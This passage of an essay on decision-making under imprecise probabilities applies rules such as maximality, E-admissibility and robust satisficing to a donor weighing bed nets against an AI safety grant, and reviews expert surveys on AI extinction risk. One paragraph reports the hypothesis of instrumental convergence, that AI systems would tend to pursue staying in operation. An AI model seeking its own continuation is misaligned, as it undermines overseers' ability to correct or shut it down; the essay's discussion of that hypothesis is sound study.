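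Participants searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Probability theory limits how much any crux can do this, because a person's present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If someone at 20% thinks a warning sign has an even chance of appearing, and would move to 30% if it did, she must move to 10% if it doesn't. A sceptic at 0.12% can assign a probability of at most 1.2% to a sign that would raise her credence to 10%. She therefore expects not to see the sign, and its absence would hardly change her view.

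One of the best cruxes they found would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one, by the participants' own estimates. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find cruxes, using AI risk as a case study. Experts draw up simplified networks of events and say how each event would change the probability of the final outcome. The method could at least show where in a chain of events two people disagree, even when neither can persuade the other.

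The groups' forecasts were closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how quickly powerful AI would arrive and transform society. It would therefore be misleading to read the sceptics' 0.12% as confidence that AI is harmless.

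Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found another possible source of disagreement. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation. People who have not encountered the main argument for a risk may base their probabilities on different considerations from those who have. More information could narrow that kind of disagreement, although it evidently did not in the two studies where participants spent weeks or months reading each other's reasons.

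### Percentages, odds and other changes of wording

In one of the institute's surveys of the public, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% to human extinction by 2100 and 2% to extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample the same questions, but had them answer by filling in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". Before answering, they saw ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president.

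| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A donor who took her inputs from this survey would get very different results depending on the wording of the question. Under the same assumptions about grants and future lives as before, a 2% risk makes Shivani's gift worth 2 million lives, while a risk of 1 in 30 million makes it worth 3.3 lives, barely more than the nets.

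The two surveys differed in more than one way, so it is hard to tell why their results differed. People filling in an empty box for a percentage may think in whole numbers and write 1% even if they consider extinction almost impossible. People shown a list that includes dying from lightning and a newborn becoming president may give lower answers, closer to one in a million. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing some people the rare events as percentages and others only common events as odds.

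Neither survey shows how the tournament's participants would have responded to the change of format. Experts who had thought about the question for years were harder to sway, and superforecasters are more used to small numbers, but the format could still have changed their answers a great deal. If it had lowered the experts' answers only a thousandfold, their 3% would have become 3 in 100,000.

Specialists' answers also depend on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts randomly assigned them different versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% among those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause such an outcome, and 10% among those asked how likely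 human inability to control future AI systems was to cause it.

The two hypotheses are nearly nested, since a loss of control over advanced AI is one way for AI advances to cause the outcome. The narrower one should therefore have received the lower probability. Each person answered only one version, so no individual was incoherent, but random groups of this size should not differ so much by chance. A third version added "within the next 100 years" to the broader question, and the median was again 5%. Taken literally, the two medians of 5% imply almost no risk after the next century. More likely, people had a rough sense of the danger and chose a familiar round number to express it.

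Such instability may mean that respondents had a definite credence that both formats measured badly. Or they may have had no definite credence before they saw the question, and the format led them to settle on one of many numbers they would have found acceptable. (Some philosophers think ranges of credence are just unstable opinion of this kind.) The medians are consistent with both interpretations. Showing respondents both of their answers could help distinguish them. Someone with a precise credence should withdraw at least one answer, while someone with an imprecise credence might keep both as ends of a range. But a person might also keep both merely to avoid admitting a mistake.

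### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should give no weight to figures like these. They consider how anyone might justify a probability to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does to price a driver's policy. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough for their frequency to be informative. No past event resembles the extinction of humanity by its own technology closely enough. Another way is to derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers can when they estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from the orbits of known objects and the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will develop and how societies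 will respond to it.

That leaves personal judgement, which others can trust only if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary forecasting records don't measure skill at rare events, and the arithmetic of the Brier score supports them. Always forecasting 1% when the right probability is 0.1% worsens a forecaster's score by an average of only 0.00008 per question, so a superforecaster could make this error for years and keep her rank. The tournament's short-run results, published after their essay, strengthen their argument, because forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions was unrelated to their views on extinction.

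The lack of a reference class is a less serious problem than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Many questions in the Good Judgment Project had no obvious reference class, or had several that gave different frequencies, and forecasters still produced useful probabilities. In *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), published a few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Alexander made a general case for probabilities that aren't based on frequencies. He argued that people who refuse to give numbers end up using phrases such as "fairly unlikely", which express the same judgement less clearly. He also denied that a probability has to convey how much the person giving it knows. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one known to be biased towards an unknown side, and people can describe the difference in evidence separately.

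Alexander's coin example is a good reply to people who think that giving a probability always implies claiming expertise, but it doesn't solve the main difficulty, which is choosing a probability for AI catastrophe. Ignorance about the second coin is symmetrical between heads and tails, so 50% is the natural choice. No such symmetry determines the probability of AI catastrophe, and the available estimates range from 1 in 30 million to 20%. Alexander also cites forecasters who have done well on one-off events. Their record supports trusting them on similar events over similar periods, but the evidence for anything beyond a few years consists mostly of the nuclear forecasts.

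Friedman and colleagues give a different reply to people who would do without probabilities: nobody can coherently support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough to justify the costs. A minister who ignores all estimates of AI risk and regulates nothing is still acting as though the risk were low enough to accept. This reply shows that decisions involve some judgement of likelihood, but not that the judgement must be a single number, because "large enough" needs only a comparison.

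Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Shivani is spending her own money and doesn't need to give anyone that kind of justification, so she can act on a probability she could not defend in public. Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons also don't show that the probability is undefined. The lack of a reference class, a theory and a record would make a definite probability very hard to find. But it would explain why a reasonable person's credence is a wide range just as well as it would explain why the probability is undefined.

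Her original sum depends on an even more distant future. The scored forecasts cover at most 25 years, and the surveys mainly cover this century, or at most whether something terrible will happen in the next ten centuries. The figure of 10¹⁵ people depends on whether the survivors' civilisation will last another hundred million years, and a forecaster who proved right about AI catastrophe by 2100 would have no record on that question.

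## Decision rules for ranges of probability, applied to an AI safety grant

Shivani has to spend her $10,000 somewhere, even if she has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in that position. An example with small numbers shows where the rules agree and differ.

Suppose the nets save 3 lives on every probability function in her representor, while an AI safety grant would change the probability of a future containing 10¹⁵ lives. On the most pessimistic function, the grant lowers that probability by 10⁻¹⁴, perhaps because it speeds up AI development. On the most optimistic function, it raises the probability by 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The grant's expected value therefore ranges from −10 to 30 lives. These figures are made up, and even the optimistic change in probability is less than 1/3,000 of the 10⁻¹⁰ in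 the 2019 calculation.

### Rules based on agreement

The statistician Peter Walley developed the rule of maximality. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless a single rival has higher expected value under every probability function in the representor. The grant is worse than the nets under the most pessimistic function and better under the most optimistic one. Neither option beats the other under every function, so Shivani may choose either.

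Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, defends maximality because it doesn't impose a preference where the probability functions disagree. He applies it to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives has indirect effects on population, economic growth and the environment, and any of these might slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. Mogensen concludes that a donor who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. He has a similar worry about work to reduce existential risk, including risk from AI, because we lack good evidence that it succeeds. But he admits he can't prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out, and he relies on intuition for that step.

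The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one function in the representor. With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality always permit the same choices, so Shivani may again choose either the grant or the nets.

Interval dominance uses less information, excluding an option only if its highest expected value is below some rival's lowest. The 3 lives saved by the nets fall inside the grant's range, so the rule permits both options. The mathematician Matthias Troffaes compares most of these rules in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) and cites a paper by Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini for interval dominance.

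Interval dominance can permit an option that is clearly worse than another. Suppose a sponsor offers to add a benefit of one life to Shivani's AI grant, whatever else happens. The improved grant is worth between −9 and 31 lives, and it is better than the original by one life on every probability function. Maximality therefore excludes the original, but interval dominance permits it because the two ranges overlap. This matters when a donor compares AI grants with each other, since their values may depend on the same uncertain facts, such as how soon powerful AI will arrive.

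### Rules that use the ends of the range

Under maximin expected value, you choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The grant's lowest expected value is −10 and the nets' is 3, so you would choose the nets. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known axioms for this rule in 1989. Troffaes compares it to playing against an opponent who picks the probability function that is worst for you. He also describes the opposite rule, under which you compare the highest expected values and would choose the grant.

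Mogensen objects that maximin requires extreme pessimism. If the grant were worth between 2.9 and a million lives, maximin would still require choosing the nets. He adds that the rule can require people to pay to avoid free information, in cases where maximality only permits it.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise in 1951. A person picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best case and gives the rest to the worst case. The grant then scores

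30α − 10(1 − α) = 40α − 10

This is more than 3 if α is above 0.325. A donor who weights the best and worst cases equally gives the grant a score of 10 and prefers it to the nets. A donor who gives the worst case three quarters of the weight gives the grant a score of zero and chooses the nets. The rule always produces a ranking, but the donor has to choose α, and the evidence about AI doesn't determine it.

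### Robust satisficing

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision*, propose a version for people who can't rely on their probabilities. You decide what outcome would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed tools for making policy decisions under deep uncertainty, and analysts who use those tools often recommend this norm. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, assess it as a norm for long-term policy, and mention existential risk from AI among the problems that make such policy important.

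We can apply the norm to Shivani by setting a target for expected lives saved. If her target is one life, the nets reach it on every probability function and the grant only on some, so she should choose the nets. If her target is ten lives, the nets never reach it and the grant sometimes does, so she should choose the grant. The recommendation switches from the nets to the grant once the target rises above three lives.

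Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two challenges to robust satisficing, one of which is that it may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to do without. Suppose one AI grant reaches the target only if powerful AI arrives before 2040, and another only if it arrives later. To decide which set of circumstances is wider, Shivani needs a way to measure them, and it is hard to see why the wider set should matter more unless it is also more probable.

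The other challenge is to explain why anyone should stop at "good enough". Suppose the target is to save one life, and one charity saves 3 lives on every probability function while another saves 5. Both meet the target on every function, so robust satisficing gives no reason to choose the charity that saves 5. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether a rule that seeks the best option while giving weight to robustness would be easier to justify.

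### When the range stops mattering

Suppose a different AI grant raises the probability of the large future by between 10⁻¹⁴ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it is worth between 10 and 50 lives. The table compares each grant with the nets.

| Rule | Grant worth −10 to 30 lives | Grant worth 10 to 50 lives |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Either | Grant |
| E-admissibility | Either | Grant |
| Interval dominance | Either | Grant |
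| Maximin expected value | Nets | Grant |
| Hurwicz | Grant if α is above 0.325, nets if below | Grant |
| Robust satisficing, target of 10 lives | Grant | Grant |
| Robust satisficing, target of 1 life | Nets | Either |

Every rule chooses the better grant, except that robust satisficing has no preference when the target is so low that the nets always reach it too. The rules disagree in the middle column because the range there extends below the nets' 3 lives. Width alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since both ranges are 40 lives wide. To avoid the dispute about rules, Shivani only needs to be confident that the grant raises the probability of the large future by more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

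The comparison is more complicated if the nets also have uncertain long-run effects. Suppose they might raise or lower the probability of the large future by up to 10⁻¹⁴. Their value then ranges from −7 to 13 lives, which overlaps with the better grant's range. Interval dominance permits both options, but maximality still requires the grant if it is worth more than the nets on every probability function. So for a donor who worries about the indirect effects of nets, it matters whether the functions most favourable to nets are also the least favourable to AI safety.

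### Adding a third option

AI safety work includes projects with opposing aims. One donor might support a careful developer, hoping it will build advanced AI before a reckless competitor does. Another might campaign for a pause in AI development. Each may think the other is making things worse.

Suppose Shivani's representor contains just two probability functions, one favouring the developer and the other favouring the pause. The table shows the expected lives saved by each option. The last row is a plan to toss a fair coin, then support the developer if it lands heads or campaign for a pause if it lands tails.

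| Option | Pro-developer function | Pro-pause function |
|---|---|---|
| Support the careful developer | 30 | −10 |
| Campaign for a pause | −10 | 30 |
| Nets | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss between developer and pause | 10 | 10 |

Before she considers the coin toss, maximality permits the nets, because neither AI option beats them under both functions. E-admissibility excludes them, because under each function one AI option or the other beats them. Mogensen thinks maximality's main fault is that it can permit an option that nobody with a precise credence drawn from the representor would choose.

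He thinks E-admissibility also has faults. It permits Shivani to choose the nets when the only alternative is the developer, and when the only alternative is the pause. It excludes the nets only when all three options are available, so no preference between two options explains the exclusion.

Mogensen's other complaint uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function supports both preferences, because the first requires the probability of black to be below one third and the second requires it to be above one third. Mogensen thinks that such a dislike of unknown chances may be rational, and counts the case in favour of maximality. The case is weaker than it looks, however, because E-admissibility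 permits each of these choices when they come up separately. A person can justify the first with a function that makes black less likely than red, and the second with one that makes black more likely.

Under either function, the coin toss gives an equal chance of 30 lives and of −10, for an average of 10. It therefore beats the nets under both functions, so maximality now excludes the nets too. Shivani could get the same result without a coin by giving $5,000 to each AI option, if the effects of her money are proportional to the amount.

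This argument works only if, on every function, at least one AI option does well. Suppose Shivani adds a function on which supporting the developer and campaigning for a pause each result in 10 more deaths. The nets are the best option on that function, and the coin toss is worth −10, so both maximality and E-admissibility permit the nets again.

### Thornley's argument that some options can be excluded

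An essay about combinations of options won the competition held as part of the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which ran from 17 to 23 August. Entrants had to respond to the unawareness argument, which Anthony DiGiovanni summarises in *Cluelessness* (2026). The argument concludes that we understand the possible consequences of our acts too coarsely for impartial concern about them to justify preferring any act to any other.

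Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley, who had made the betting arguments under Masrani's post, won the first prize of $2,500. Magnus Vinding, one of two entrants who tied for second place, won $1,500. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton. They did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry, and they had not significantly changed their minds.

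In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), Thornley considers a claim X about which you know so little that your probabilities for it range from below 1% to above 99%. You can bet on X, which saves 100 lives if X is true, bet against X, which saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. If X has probability p, the bets save 100p and 100(1 − p) lives in expectation, so the better one always saves at least 50. Thornley thinks that saving one life for certain would be wrong here, even though each bet is worse than that on some of your probability functions.

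He expects some readers to reject that intuition, so he also gives an argument from three principles that he thinks DiGiovanni accepts. They concern what you can expect your idealised self to conclude after reflecting perfectly on your present evidence:

- If any function in your representor ranks B above A, you can't expect your idealised self to rank A above B.
- If every function ranks A above B, you can expect it.
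- If you can expect it, you are justified in preferring A to B on impartial grounds.

Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets saves 50 lives in expectation on every probability function. The last two principles justify preferring this to the certain option, so the conclusion that such a preference is never justified must be false.

Thornley calls an option "nowhere-optimal" if it doesn't have the highest expected value under any function in the representor. In 1984 the economist David Pearce proved that, for any such option, some lottery over the other options has a higher expected value under every function. This result requires the set of options to be finite or suitably well behaved, and the representor to contain every weighted average of its members.

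Shivani's example shows why the averages matter. If the nets saved 20 lives, they would be nowhere-optimal under her original two functions, since one of the AI options would save 30 under each. But maximality would still permit the nets, because no lottery between the AI options would save more than 20 under both functions. Adding a function halfway between the two removes this disagreement, because each AI option is worth only 10 lives on it and the nets are best. With such averages included, maximality and E-admissibility give the same verdicts whenever lotteries are available.

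The lottery that beats an option may be too complicated for anyone to identify. Thornley therefore turns to options that are "somewhere-uniquely-optimal", meaning that they alone have the highest expected value under some function. No alternative can be better than such an option on every function, and lotteries are no exception, because a lottery's expected value is an average of the values of the options in it. From this he derives a partial rule for choice:

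1. It is wrong to choose a nowhere-optimal option.
2. It is permissible to choose a somewhere-uniquely-optimal option.

The rule leaves open what to do about options that only ever tie for best. Thornley suggests finding a permissible option by asking what probabilities you would give if forced to name numbers, then choosing the option with the highest expected value on those probabilities. If several options tie, you can break the tie by adjusting a probability very slightly.

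Thornley says this rule takes clueless people almost back to maximising expected value. One commenter thought "almost" understated the difference, since a person with imprecise credences could use one probability function today and another tomorrow. Thornley agreed that he may have overstated the similarity. For Shivani the difference is considerable. If she can choose only between the nets and the grant worth −10 to 30 lives, each is uniquely best on some function, so the rule lets her choose either. If the alternatives to the nets are the developer and the pause, the rule excludes the nets but doesn't tell her which side of the AI debate to support.

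### Clifton's replies

Clifton thinks that being the best option under a single function is very weak support. He gives the example of someone who works for a relatively responsible AI company. Staying might be uniquely best under one function and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He is reluctant to let such support override other plausible moral views, such as the common-sense view that saving children from malaria is excellent.

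Thornley accepts that other moral considerations can make it permissible, all things considered, to choose an option his rule excludes, which limits the rule's practical force. In Shivani's example, the rule excludes the nets because a coin toss would do better under both functions. It also allows her to skip the toss and support the developer, even though this would mean 10 lives lost under one of the functions.

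Clifton also doubts that anyone can tell which options are nowhere-optimal. Thornley's example is a gift of $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. To be the best option, that gift would have to be better than giving $4.99 or $5.01, and he finds it hard to see how reflection alone could reveal something special about exactly $5. But the same reasoning applies to almost any gift to any organisation, including an AI safety organisation.

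Thornley replied that if there are finitely many options, then under each function some option must have the highest expected value. He suggested looking at extremes, such as giving away all your money, because nobody can give more. He admitted that giving it all a millisecond earlier or later might seem just as good, but he thought it would be more forgivable to choose an option that fails on such a fine scale than one that fails when we describe the alternatives coarsely.

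The test also has a logical gap. A commenter pointed out that an option can fail to be better than both its neighbours because it ties with them, and an option that ties for best is not nowhere-optimal. Thornley agreed that the test doesn't work. If his example also included saving 50 lives for certain, that option would never be the only best one, but no lottery between the two bets would be at least as good on every function and better on some. He now proposes asking whether you could, on ideal reflection, judge that an act has the highest expected value or ties for it. He still thinks the $5 gift fails, but he says the new test is much harder to carry out.

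Clifton's third doubt is about randomising. In the example, Shivani prefers the coin toss to the nets. But she knows that once the coin lands she will have to support either the developer or the pause, and she prefers neither of them to the nets. Clifton thinks she should not have to prefer the toss when she knows she will lose that preference as soon as she sees the result. He would like the rule changed to avoid this, but he offers no way to do so and suspects that any change would have drawbacks.

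Thornley gives a possible counterexample. If you can help either Amy or Bobby, you may prefer tossing a coin to helping Bobby outright, because tossing is fairer, even though you don't prefer helping Amy to helping Bobby. Fairness supports randomising between people with equal claims, but it is harder to see what would be unfair about just buying nets.

He also points out an even stranger consequence of his principles. Suppose Shivani can burn her money, which saves nobody. A lottery with a 60% chance of burning the money, a 20% chance of supporting the developer and a 20% chance of campaigning for a pause is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 4 lives under either function. Unanimity requires her to prefer this lottery to the nets, although its most likely result is burning the money, which is worse than the nets under every function. Thornley doesn't advise anyone to choose lotteries, since a lottery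 is never uniquely best. He uses them only to rule out other options.

To avoid the problem, Clifton suggested adding functions to the representor on which the coin isn't independent of the facts about AI. On the most extreme of these, the coin always lands on the AI option that does harm, so the toss is worth −10 lives and no longer beats the nets on every function. Thornley objected that no amount of reflection would lead you to believe that an ordinary coin is connected to AI policy like this. Clifton answered that the extra functions might describe how a consistent person chooses, rather than what she believes. That answer would keep the nets from being ruled out, but it gives up the idea that the representor contains only opinions a reasonable person might reach, which was the original reason for taking every function in it into account.

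### Vinding's degrees of justification

Vinding's competition essay, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, criticises maximality because its verdicts change suddenly. If an AI grant is worth between 2.9 and 30 lives, maximality allows Shivani to choose the nets. If slight evidence raises the lower end to 3.1, she must choose the grant. Yet far stronger evidence that raises the lower end from −10 to 2.9 leaves the verdict unchanged. Vinding argues that support for one option over another should come in degrees.

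His illustrative measure gives full preference to an option that is better on every function. In other cases, the degree to which A is preferable to B is

(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B)

The grant worth −10 to 30 lives has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 20. The nets have a midpoint of 3 and a half-width of zero. The grant is therefore preferable to degree (10 − 3)/20 = 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the grant's lower end were 2.9, just below the nets' value, the degree would be about 0.99, compared with 1 if the lower end were exactly 3.

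When one option has a single value, the measure is the share of the other option's range above that value minus the share below it. The grant's range spans 40 lives, with 27 above the nets' value and 13 below, so the measure is 67.5% − 32.5% = 35%. This is not the probability that the grant is better, since Shivani has put no weights on the functions. It also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. If the future contained a thousand times as many lives, the grant's range would run from −10,000 to 30,000 lives, but the measure would rise only to just under 50%.

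Vinding recommends putting resources into the best-supported strategies while keeping each wager in proportion to its strength. He suggests doing research to improve our estimates, and building up money and capable people for later use. He treats the formula as one simple example of a graded approach and doesn't claim it is the best.

Mogensen praised the objections to maximality but was unsure how to understand the alternative. Maximality determines whether one option should be preferred to another, which seems to be a yes-or-no question. He wanted Vinding to clarify how a preference of degree 0.35 relates to that question. The formula at least favours the grant, as does a Hurwicz rule that gives equal weight to the best and worst cases. Vinding defends the midpoint partly because it avoids a bias towards optimism or pessimism, though one could call equal weights arbitrary.

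Clifton objects that the formula's ranking can change when we add consequences that are the same whichever option we choose. Suppose Shivani has three probability functions, A, B and C, and other people's actions will either save 20 lives or cause 20 deaths, whatever she does.

| | Function A | Function B | Function C | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | −10 | −10 | 30 | 10 |
| Nets | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
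| Other people's actions | −20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Grant plus other people's actions | −30 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Nets plus other people's actions | −17 | 23 | −17 | 3 |

At first the grant is preferable to degree 0.35. After Shivani includes the other people's actions, the nets are preferable to degree 0.325, although the difference between the two options has not changed on any function. Clifton considers this a serious defect in a measure of which option is better. Vinding replies that we are comparing expectations about total outcomes, and that background events may reasonably affect such a comparison. But a donor can separate her own effects from the background in many ways, and her choice of charity should not depend on which way she uses.

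Clifton would instead compare options by the midpoint of the differences between them. On the three functions, the grant differs from the nets by −13, −13 and 27 lives, so the midpoint is 7 with or without the other people's actions. But this rule can produce circular preferences. Suppose three options save (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) lives on the three functions. The first then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by half a life. Clifton isn't sure that graded preferences need to avoid such circles, but a donor who has to pick one of the three can't use circular preferences to choose.

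His main concern is that the boundaries of a real representor are hopelessly vague, so we may not even be able to say whether one option is to some degree preferable to another. In the original comparison, the grant and the nets have equal midpoints if the grant's lower end is −24 lives instead of −10. Shivani would therefore have to know whether the grant, on the worst reasonable estimate, lowers the probability of a large future by 10⁻¹⁴ or by 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The first favours the grant and the second favours the nets, and it is hard to imagine evidence about AI safety work that could distinguish between them.

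## Hypothetical cases and simulations that test imprecise credences

All of these decision rules depend on the assumption that a reasonable person's credences can form a range. Philosophers mostly test that assumption with hypothetical cases, which are simple enough that we can work out what someone with such credences would do and ask whether it makes sense.

### Ellsberg's urns

One of the main arguments for using ranges of probabilities involves an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The table shows four bets on a single draw, each with a $100 prize.

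| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 | $66.67 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 | $100 |

Someone who ranks bets by their lowest expected value makes the same choices as the people Mogensen described, picking red over black but "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". The range of probabilities explains these choices only when combined with a decision rule. Maximality permits either bet in each pair, and a person who values each bet at the midpoint of its range of expected values is indifferent between the bets in both pairs.

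According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Katie Steele argues that if people had precise credences and merely couldn't find them by introspection, their rational choices would still fit a single probability function. The choices in Ellsberg's case fit none, so anyone who considers them rational has to accept that credences themselves can be imprecise.

The pattern may also have a cause other than a dislike of unknown chances, and some experiments found it to be less common than people usually assume. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do, so it makes sense to be suspicious. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people carry this suspicion over to the urn and choose as if the other side could manipulate the odds. Nobody sets the odds of an AI catastrophe to win a bet against Shivani, so if suspicion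 is the cause, the urn gives her no reason to prefer the nets.

### Choosing between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁴

Suppose Shivani has read everything there is on AI grants and asks whether hers would lower the risk by 10⁻¹³ or by 10⁻¹⁴. Nothing she has read favours either number. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni argues that picking one is a problem because it's arbitrary, not because it's difficult or uncomfortable. Elga rejects ranges of probabilities but gives a good example of what motivates them. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? It seems wrong to settle on a number such as 54% or 18%, and more computing power wouldn't help you choose one.

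Shivani's choice between 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁴ does not affect where she should give. With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, the grant would save 100 or 10 lives in expectation, and both are more than the nets save. At 10⁻¹⁵ it would save only one, which is fewer than the nets save. If her evidence also fails to separate 10⁻¹⁴ from 10⁻¹⁵, where the money goes depends on an arbitrary choice of exponent.

She might try to avoid an arbitrary choice by spreading her credence evenly over the candidates. The philosopher Jake Chandler points out that the result depends on how she describes the quantity. If she spreads her credence evenly over reductions from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰, the average is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is worth 50,000 lives. If she writes the same reductions as "1 in X" and spreads her credence evenly over X, from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶, the average is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is worth 1.4 lives, fewer than the nets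 would save.

A defender of precise credences can answer, as Elga allows, that several precise credences may be reasonable on the same evidence. Two donors who have read the same material could then disagree about AI grants without either being irrational. In practice this is close to maximality, except that each donor has to stick to her own number from one choice to the next. Ranges are partly arbitrary too, because a person has to decide where they end.

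### Credences that further thought would move

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis gives a rival account of deep uncertainty. He thinks Shivani should have a precise credence and also keep track of how fragile or resilient it is, meaning how easily further thought would change it.

Suppose someone gives equal credence to every possible bias of a coin she has never tossed. Her credence in heads is 1/2, and one toss that lands heads raises it to 2/3. If she had already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses, her credence would also be 1/2, but another head would raise it only to about 0.505. A precise credence can therefore reflect how much evidence it is based on. But this doesn't make Ellsberg's choices rational, because a single bet on heads has the same expected value whether she has seen no tosses or 100.

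Lewis uses fragility to decide which questions to think about. Clicking "donate" a second later might change which children are born centuries from now, but no amount of thought would show which second is better, so he ignores the question. He is also very unsure whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the distant future. But he would expect a week's thought to move that estimate, and the stakes are so high that spending the week this way might be worth more than refining the estimate of how many lives bed nets save. If he had to choose immediately, he would go with his best guess.

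Lewis defends such guesses with his own forecasting record. In December 2017 he gave a 10% probability that, by the end of 2018, another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro. He knew almost nothing about politics in the 27 countries, and none of them scheduled one. Someone with a wide range of probabilities might have been unable to say whether to bet against a referendum at even odds. Lewis and the median forecaster both beat chance across many such questions, and he infers that similar guesses about long-run effects are better than nothing. The large studies of forecasts over months support the claim that such forecasts beat chance. His inference about long-run effects rests only on analogy, since nobody has ever scored a guess about how economic growth affects the distant future.

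DiGiovanni replies that having a range is different from expecting to change one's mind. A person may suspend judgement because she thinks her evidence doesn't fix any number, not because she hopes to find the right one by thinking longer. He also doubts that forecasting records settle whether our guesses about total consequences beat chance. We would have to weigh those records against reasons for distrust, such as people's tendency to think of hypotheses they find interesting, and he thinks it is unclear how to do this.

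Spending on research can make sense whether someone's credence is merely fragile or she has suspended judgement, so it's hard to tell from that spending which account fits her. A better test is to suppose that Shivani must choose between the two gifts now, and that nobody will ever learn more about either. She will choose by her best guess if her credence is merely fragile, but will still have no preference if she has suspended judgement.

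She has to pick something in both cases, so we need to look at how she responds to improvements. With precise credences, she switches from the nets to the grant at a single point as we add guaranteed benefits to the grant. If she was exactly indifferent at the start, one extra life is enough to make her switch. With a range of credences, she may be willing to choose either option across a wide band of improvements. Random mistakes could produce similar behaviour, so an experimenter would also want to ask whether she regards her earlier choices as errors.

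Lewis quotes the economist Philip Trammell's proposed test of whether guesses track the truth. On the standard view, people who write down numbers immediately should pick the better option slightly more often than chance. On Trammell's model of cluelessness, guesses do no better than chance for an initial period, which could last a fraction of a second or thousands of years. Lewis takes the success of quick forecasts as a sign that this period is usually short. Researchers could measure it on hard questions with known answers, but not on the questions that matter to Shivani.

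### Refusing two bets that together guarantee a gain

Elga's argument against ranges uses two bets on a claim H, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. You hear about both bets in advance, decide on A, and then immediately decide on B, with no change in your opinion of H in between. The table shows the expected gains for three probability functions in a representor in which the probability of H ranges from 10% to 80%.

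| | H at 10% | H at 50% | H at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $12.50 | $2.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | −$7.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |

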